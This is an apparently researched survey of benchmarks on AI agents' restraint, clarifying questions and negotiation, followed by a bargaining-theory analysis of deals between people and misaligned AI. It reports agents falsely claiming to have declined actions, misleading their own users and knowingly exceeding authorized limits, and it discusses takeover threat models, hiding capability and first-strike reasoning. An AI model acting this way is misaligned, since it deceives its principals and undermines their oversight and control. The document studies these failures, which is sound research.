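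Agents recognised some reasons for stopping much more easily than others. On average, they got 67% of pairs right when they lacked a suitable tool, 33% when the user's requirements contradicted each other, and 28% when they found conflicting evidence. The consequences of a mistake made little difference. Agents held back correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of those that only asked for a report. An agent that weighed the harm of a mistake against the burden of a question should have been more careful with tasks that would have changed something.

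Holding back is also of limited use if the agent doesn't tell the user. When agents should have held back, they did so and told the user in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8%, they took no action but didn't tell the user. In 19.7%, they went ahead without objecting, and in 2.6% they acted and then claimed to have declined, which leaves the user believing that nothing has happened. GPT-5.1 made this last error in about one in ten runs on tasks that would have changed something.

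Models that were better at finishing tasks weren't reliably better at holding back. A model that completed one task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the other. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back by 13 and 22 percentage points over earlier ones, whereas newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at holding back. Restraint therefore probably depends on how developers train a model and may not improve with capability.

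Language models wrote these tasks, and GPT-5.4 judged the agents' replies. Three human reviewers checked 100 of the pairs, and each found at least 94 of them well designed. Each model attempted each task only once, and the benchmark predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

### Missed questions and needless ones

An agent can fail to ask a question it needed answered, or ask one that wasn't worth the interruption. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on 419 incomplete programming requests and 80 complete ones. Each incomplete request came with a list of the questions that needed answers, and the agent could ask up to five. The table gives the share of listed questions the agent missed, and the share of its own questions that were needless because they matched nothing new on the list. It compares models that chose their own questions with the same models using CONTRA,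 the paper's method for selecting questions.

| Model | Missed, deciding for itself | Needless, deciding for itself | Missed, using CONTRA | Needless, using CONTRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 86% | 79% | 65% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 84% | 58% | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 41% | 63% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 55% | 56% | 41% |

GPT-5.5 asked the fewest needless questions of the four models, but it also left 85% of the necessary questions unasked and guessed the answers instead.

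CONTRA selects questions whose answers would change the program. The model first writes many candidate questions, each with two plausible answers, and drops any that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if at least two programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ. It then asks the questions it kept one at a time, skipping any that earlier answers have settled.

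Running the programs removes some good questions along with the bad ones. With GPT-5-mini, this step reduced needless questions from 72% to 64% but raised missed ones from 61% to 65%. A good question can fail the check because the test inputs don't reveal the difference. The scoring also counts a sensible question as needless if it isn't on the benchmark's list.

The method also depends on the agent being able to try out both answers beforehand. A coding agent can run six programs in seconds, but a travel assistant can't test six trips to learn whether its principal minds the heat.

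In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) assigned coding and the search for gaps in a request to separate agents. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system solved 69.4% of software problems with some information removed, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It asked few questions on simple problems and more on complex ones, as an agent that judged its own uncertainty well would.

Fang and colleagues, who had a rival method of their own, retested this approach on their own benchmark and got less encouraging results. Averaged over the four models, it missed 76% of the necessary questions, and 67% of the questions it asked were needless. A model deciding alone missed 81%, and 58% of its questions were needless. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Edwards and Schuster measured whether the code worked, while Fang and colleagues measured whether the questions matched a list.

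Part of the difficulty may be that agents don't distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. An agent can be unsure what its principal meant or unsure whether its next action will work, and the principal can usually help only with the first. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prompting models to treat the two separately improved their requests for clarification on several benchmarks.

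### Agents that are told to ask

Instructions strongly affect whether agents ask at all. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that earlier models seldom asked about incomplete software requests unless explicitly encouraged to, and even then struggled to tell incomplete requests from complete ones. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well agents ask when clarifying is part of the task.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) created three ambiguous versions of each of 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing a technical condition or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Eleven agents then questioned a scripted user. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing conditions and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93%. GPT-5-Coder averaged 1.5 conversation turns per condition, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

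These scores can't show whether an agent would bother someone whose request was clear, because every request in the test was ambiguous. The average number of turns leaves out conditions that an agent never found, so an agent could look quick by finding only the easy ones. Some of the paper's comparisons also don't match its scores. It describes a lead of about 20 percentage points in spotting missing conditions at the first attempt, but the scores are 66.1% and 63.1%.

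*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) set a more realistic challenge, with 100 software projects based on jobs for which clients of the freelance platform Upwork had paid at least $4,000 each. An agent could question a simulated client for as long as it chose, but then had to build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra's software passed every test on 67 projects, Claude Opus 5's on 63 and GLM-5.3 Flash's on 39.

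With two of the nine models, the researchers also measured how much the conversation helped.

| Model | Projects passed with no conversation | With a conversation | With all requirements supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Talking to the client recovered more than half of the performance lost to missing requirements. Some of the remaining loss came from agents misunderstanding the client's answers. Depending on the model, they misstated 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. Even when given all the requirements, both models failed at least a quarter of the projects, so asking better questions wouldn't be enough to make them reliable contractors.

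SWE-Clar instructed agents to clarify the important details, so the results don't show whether agents would have done so without being told. The simulated client also answered from a complete set of requirements, and a second model checked each reply for accuracy before the agent saw it. Real clients forget things and contradict themselves, so agents would probably do worse with them.

### When the answer arrives

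The value of a question also depends on how much work the agent has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They started an agent on 84 tasks with missing information, then supplied that information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally takes. The table covers two of their three benchmarks, MCP-Atlas (short tasks that use software tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repairs), and shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

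| When the agent learns the missing information | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Data source, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it after 70% did not help. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so an agent that chooses the wrong tools at first wastes most of its actions. In code repair, an agent that learned the goal 90% of the way through still did much better than one that never learned it.

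According to the paper's abstract, getting any kind of clarification after the midpoint is worse than never asking. The paper's scores don't support this, since providing any of the four kinds of missing information still helped with code repairs at the 90% mark, so an agent that discovers a gap late in a repair should still ask. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because each column in the table rests on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model.

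Gulati and colleagues also recorded when three models asked clarifying questions without being prompted, in 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Because every task lacked some information, asking in about half of the sessions isn't obviously too much, though Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. Their conclusion that no model asked at the best time relies on results from the other benchmarks, because telling agents the goal early made no measurable difference on the office tasks.

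GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of these sessions and Claude in 11%. Claude may have done better because it asked better questions or because it was better at the tasks themselves.

### Negotiating with the user present

Asking is more complicated when the agent is bargaining with someone else, because the principal depends on it to report how the talks are going. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, such as selling a used car or dividing $100. Some agents worked alone from a written description of what their user wanted. Others had a simulated user who briefed them, answered questions and had to approve the final deal.

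Agents with a user obtained payouts 13.7% higher on average. The gain was largest when the two sides haggled over a single sum, and it was not significant in two games that required trading items each side valued differently. The gain disappeared when the user replied to everything with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". When the user had a proper conversation with the agent at the start and gave only such replies afterwards, the gain was 7.0%. The agents therefore benefited from what the user told them, and about half of the benefit came from the first conversation.

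The same agents misled their own users in 14.3% of games. In one game, an agent urged its user to accept a deal, saying the seller wouldn't lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Agents with a user were also more likely to mislead the other side, presenting a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.4% of games, compared with 2.9% for agents working alone. Neither misleading the user nor misleading the other side brought noticeably better payouts.

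Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its user in half of its games, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in only 1.6%. A principal who approves a deal after hearing a false account of the talks has only nominal control over it, so her approval protects her far less with a model like Haiku 4.5.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the user's presence, because agents working alone received the user's exact preferences in writing, while the others had to learn them by talking. The 14.3% also has no baseline, since an agent working alone has no user to mislead. Still, agents misled even the user who left everything to them in 8.6% of games, so merely having someone to report to created opportunities for error.

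### How people supervise agents at work

Simulated users reply at once, aren't bothered by interruptions and usually have the answer. They are useful for comparing agents, but they can't show how much questions disrupt real users' work, how often real users answer wrongly or whether they read what they approve. A designer needs to know all three to set a threshold for asking.

Anthropic has some evidence from real users of Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, the agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that these requests lead to approval fatigue.

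Users can turn off an agent's approval requests, and experienced users do so more often. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. The figure was over 40% for people who had used it for at least 750 sessions, according to notes on the study by jc-aiwiki. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

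These two changes are compatible. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent work for longer and step in when something seems unusual. They no longer approve each action, but they can still stop the agent.

The rise in automatic approval isn't purely a sign of trust. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reprinted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic notes that some users may just be changing the default setting to suit themselves. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the product, which would make the remaining users look more trusting than users in general.

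Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that the agent did this twice as often as people interrupted it, though this may hold only for the most complex tasks. The ratio doesn't show whether the agent asked the right questions, because users interrupt only for mistakes they notice, and nobody recorded the questions it should have asked but didn't.

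Anthropic concludes from the study that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. Part of its evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But this measures how well a model finishes tasks, which in AgentAbstain was nearly unrelated to how well it held back. METR's estimate is therefore a weak reason to give an agent more freedom where its mistakes would be hard to undo.

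In a newer analysis of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic studied whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. The study concerns the principal's abilities more than the agent's restraint.

### Limits misjudged and limits ignored

An agent that exceeds its authority may have misjudged what its principal wanted, or it may have known the limit and crossed it anyway. Asking better questions could prevent the first failure but not the second, because the agent already knew the limit.

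In some of the AgentAbstain failures, models disregarded limits they had just mentioned. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking material as confidential and embargoed, then produced the material. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required check was unavailable, then made $500 transfers without authorization. By contrast, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. They should have checked first, but they didn't knowingly ignore anything.

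In 74% of the failures where the reason for stopping emerged only during the work, the agent had already seen that reason. It may not have understood it, since an agent can read two conflicting dates without realising that the conflict matters.

Incidents outside these benchmarks are harder to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model working on long tasks that had posted publicly against its instructions. Of the year's cases, this one most resembles disregard of a known limit, although a model can also lose track of an instruction during a long task. In a case disclosed in September, an agent accessed a Medicare portal. It may have done so despite a restriction or because it thought the site was part of its task. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after testing whether it kept to its authorized scope, but that decision doesn't show the cause, since a model could fail such tests through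 either misjudgment or disregard.

A principal can protect herself without knowing why an agent fails to stop. In AgentAbstain, three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have held back, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money. A transfer limit that the models couldn't change would also have stopped them, whether they had misread the request or ignored a rule.

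## Whether people and AI systems with different aims can make deals

A transfer limit protects a principal only as long as the AI can't get around it. An AI that has its own aims and some chance of escaping control could try to override people instead of reaching an agreement with them. Political scientists have long studied the similar question of why states fight wars when a settlement would leave both sides better off.

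### A range of acceptable terms

Suppose people and an AI both want a resource worth 1, such as a stock of computing power. In a conflict, the AI would win all of it with probability 0.2 and would lose 0.05 from fighting, whatever the outcome. Fighting is therefore worth 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 to the AI, so it accepts any share above 0.15. People would win with probability 0.8 and would lose 0.10 from fighting. Fighting is worth 0.8 − 0.10 = 0.70 to them, so they do better by conceding any share below 0.30. Any share for the AI between 0.15 and 0.30 is better for both sides than a conflict.

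Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that such a range exists whenever fighting is costly, the two sides can divide what they want, and neither likes gambling for its own sake. The range here is 0.15 wide, the sum of the two costs. He then asked why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway, and found two convincing reasons: they may have private information and gain by misrepresenting it, or they may be unable to make binding promises.

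### Strength that only one side knows

If the AI thinks its chance of winning is 0.4 and people think it is 0.2, the AI wants at least 0.35 and people will concede at most 0.30. The range of deals both sides would accept disappears whenever the AI's estimate is more than 0.15 above people's estimate.

Uncertainty can lead to conflict even when people's beliefs are reasonable. Suppose they know that the AI is either weak, with a 0.2 chance of winning a fight, or strong, with a 0.5 chance, but only the AI knows which. The least it will accept is 0.15 if it is weak and 0.45 if it is strong. If people can make only one offer, 0.45 always avoids a fight and leaves them 0.55. An offer of 0.15 leaves them 0.85 if the AI is weak, but if it is strong they have to fight, which is worth 0.40 to them. If they think there is a one-in-three chance that it is strong, the low offer is worth 0.70 on average.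 They therefore do better to make the low offer, even though it carries a one-in-three chance of a conflict that both sides could have avoided.

Asking the AI how strong it is doesn't help, because a weak AI would also claim to be strong, and a strong AI may prefer to hide its strength. In Fearon's example from 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war with Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake by explaining its plans, because that would have made the plans less likely to work. Similarly, if an AI proved it could escape by showing its developers how, they could block that route.

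### Promises that don't bind

Suppose people pay the AI in advance out of other funds and believe it will keep the peace with probability 0.7. Peace is worth 0.30 more to them than fighting, so they will pay at most 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21. If the AI thinks there is a 0.7 chance that they will let it keep the money, it needs at least 0.15/0.7, or about 0.214, so they can't agree even though each thinks the other is probably honest. If both probabilities were 0.8, any payment between about 0.19 and 0.24 would work.

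A side whose power is growing has more trouble making a promise the other side can believe. Suppose a tenth of the resource's value comes this year and the rest later, and the AI's chance of winning will rise to 0.5 next year. People would then accept as little as 0.40 of what remained, so the AI could demand the other 0.60. Even if the AI gave them all of this year's value, they would end up with only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.46, which is less than the 0.70 that fighting now is worth to them. The AI would gain if it could convincingly promise not to use its future strength, but people have no reason to believe that promise.

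Fearon points out that in such cases the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Powell (2006) likewise links several kinds of bargaining failure to large, rapid shifts in power. One possible remedy, based on Fearon's model, is for the rising side to give up some of the sources of its new strength. For example, an AI could accept limits on its future computing power, if people could enforce them.

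The advantage of attacking first can also eliminate the range of deals both sides would accept. If the AI would win with probability 0.3 by attacking first but only 0.1 if people attacked first, it needs 0.25 to stay peaceful, and people will concede at most 0.20. Repeated interaction doesn't solve this problem if the loser is permanently eliminated. Fearon doubts that such advantages often rule out peace, but thinks they make other disputes harder to settle.

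Better ways of making commitments would help, but they could also lock each side into incompatible demands. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers AI systems that can bind themselves in ways people can't. If one irrevocably demands 50% of a resource and the other 70%, bargaining fails and each does whatever it had planned for that case, which may be to fight. Conditional commitments can avoid some of these clashes, but each system may gain by committing early, before it knows what the other has done.

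### Why people might offer deals

People would have little to bargain over with an AI that reliably accepted correction and shutdown. Supporters of deals see them as a fallback in case training fails to produce such an AI and monitoring fails to contain the one it does produce. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical misaligned AI in March 2028 that would like to take power but knows it isn't capable enough to be confident of succeeding. Such an AI might prefer a modest, certain payment to a risky attempt at takeover.

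In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the law professor Peter Salib says of powerless agents, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider future AI systems at least as capable as people. Under current law, these systems would be the property of the companies that made them. A company would want to replace a system that shared 40% of its goals with one that shared 80%, and the first system would have reason to resist. They argue that each side would do best to disable the other first, although both would prefer peace to conflict.

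Salib and Goldstein reject three simple ways to keep the peace between people and AI systems. Threatening an AI with punishment adds little if it already expects its owners to switch it off. Giving it a right not to be switched off has limited value if people can't credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems become more capable. A contract wouldn't work because there might be nobody left to sue after a serious breach.

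They propose instead that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI could then trade a medical discovery for computing time, and many small bargains like this would give both sides something to lose by fighting. If each side in the numerical example gained 0.1 from trade during peace, the AI would accept any share above 0.05, and people would concede up to 0.40. Even with the first-strike advantage described above, the two could agree on a share between 0.15 and 0.30.

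Trade does less to solve the problem of growing power. An AI that could dictate terms next year could also demand most of people's gains from trade, and owning property might help it become that strong. The argument also assumes people will still have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think people may for a long time, because even an AI that is better at everything could gain by leaving some tasks to them. They accept that these rights wouldn't prevent every conflict.

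### Paying for what is cheap

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying an AI's unintended aims when doing so takes few resources, as may be true of some aims. This needs no change in the law. For example, developers could give a high score to an AI that mainly wants one from an automated grader, as long as nobody catches it undermining the developers' control. A small bonus for good work would keep it trying.

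Developers would experiment to find a payment that the AI values as much as a 99% chance of getting the cheap thing it wants most. If the AI has only aims that are cheap to satisfy, it should then attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is more than 0.99 times the probability it assigns to being paid. An AI that is 90% sure of being paid would need about an 89% chance of success. One with a 20% chance of success would cooperate as long as it thought the payment was more than about 20% likely.

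The proposal could backfire if the AI also has ambitious aims. If 90% of its motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the easy part may leave the desire for power as its main motive. Redwood Research also warns that a satisfied AI might work less hard, and that the approach can't keep people safe from an AI vastly more powerful than they are.

### Why a deal could still be bad for people

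An agreement can be better for people than a conflict and still leave them much worse off than they are now. In the numerical example, people who now control the whole resource would have to give up between 0.15 and 0.30 of it. If the AI were certain to win, they could keep at most 0.05, the share the AI would lose by fighting. The prospect of a bargain is therefore a poor reason to build an AI that might be able to defeat people.

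Offering deals can also reward threats. Each 0.01 that the AI adds to its chance of winning raises both ends of the range by 0.01, so an AI that expects to bargain has reason to increase its ability to fight. Paying for confessions has a similar drawback. Transformer suggests that if developers offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme to sell them the evidence. Payments that stop when developers catch bad behaviour avoid this problem, but they give the AI no reason to confess.

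### What stands in the way

Three kinds of obstacles can prevent deals between people and AI systems with different aims: the gains may be too small, the AI may not trust people, and people may not be able to trust the AI. Early proposals focused mainly on people's inability to make credible promises. By 2026, some researchers thought that problem was easier to solve than commonly believed and that the other two deserved as much attention.

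Deals produce the largest gains when the AI is moderately strong. In the example, an AI with less than a 0.05 chance of winning wouldn't fight even if people offered it nothing, while one that was certain to win would leave people almost nothing. If AI systems move quickly between these two levels of strength, developers may have little time in which a deal is both necessary and possible on terms people could accept. The company negotiating the deal may also lack the authority to offer what the AI wants. It can donate money or reserve computing time, but it can't bind a government or future generations.

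An AI has good reason to doubt any offer it receives. Researchers often test models in invented situations, and Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer that developers have a particular incentive to trick models into revealing misalignment. If an AI confesses, developers may also retrain it or keep it out of use. And because an AI can't legally own property, someone could take back whatever it had earned.

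A developer can reduce these doubts by making a quick, irreversible payment that the AI can check, such as a donation to a charity it chose. Pan's colleague Lukas Finnveden and two co-authors propose that companies mark genuine offers with a reliable "honest" tag and compensate models they deceive in safety tests. Many of those tests depend on deception, so a company that gave it up entirely would lose some of its best ways of finding misaligned models.

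People's ability to trust the AI depends on what they are buying.

| What people would buy | Whether they could check it at once | How consistently the AI would have to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of hidden aims or past sabotage | Usually | One conversation could be enough |
| Honest work on safety research | Only for some tasks | Across many copies and tasks |
| A promise not to seize power | No | In nearly every copy, for a long time |

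Some researchers doubt that anyone can bargain with a model whose aims seem to change from one conversation to the next. This is a strong objection to deals in which a model promises not to seize power, since an agreement with one copy may not bind the others. It is a weaker objection to deals in which a model provides evidence, because people can check the evidence and compensate the model immediately. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* argues that much of the benefit of a deal may come from learning that an AI is misaligned. People might then be too frightened to use the AI widely, which would reduce the deal's other benefits.

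### Offers made to real models

There is little evidence from actual offers. Transformer describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic on Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model. They tested whether it would stop deceiving experimenters if it could object to tasks it disliked. In one version, objecting could also earn a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000.

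However, the money had no more effect on Claude's behaviour than a chance to raise its objections directly with Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. Claude may have wanted someone to hear its objections, or it may have just followed an invitation to object. Either way, the result gives little support to the idea that paying a model makes it more honest.

Redwood Research also reports an informal trial, on Claude Opus 4.6, of the procedure for finding preferences that are cheap to satisfy. In one of two attempts, the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly plus $5 for completing the task. In the other, it refused to choose and denied having such preferences. The experimenter donated the $55. Two attempts can't show whether the model had no hidden preferences, didn't believe the offer or thought it should deny having any preferences.

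### Experiments that would help

Researchers could learn more by training a model to conceal a known aim and then offering to pay it for revealing that aim. They would need to vary the payment at random, deliver what they promised, and compare the results with those from a simple request for honesty. The case for deals would be much stronger if larger payments produced more true confessions, but payment would be unnecessary if the request worked just as well. Researchers could also tell a second group of models about the payments during training to see whether the prospect of a reward led to more scheming.

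Experiments could also test whether models can tell real offers from fake ones, and whether a record of kept promises makes them more willing to accept. It would be much harder to find out whether an AI would keep its side of a bargain after becoming strong enough to break it. We can't learn that from tests on weaker models, so people who expect AI capabilities to grow quickly have reason to prefer deals that both sides can complete at once.
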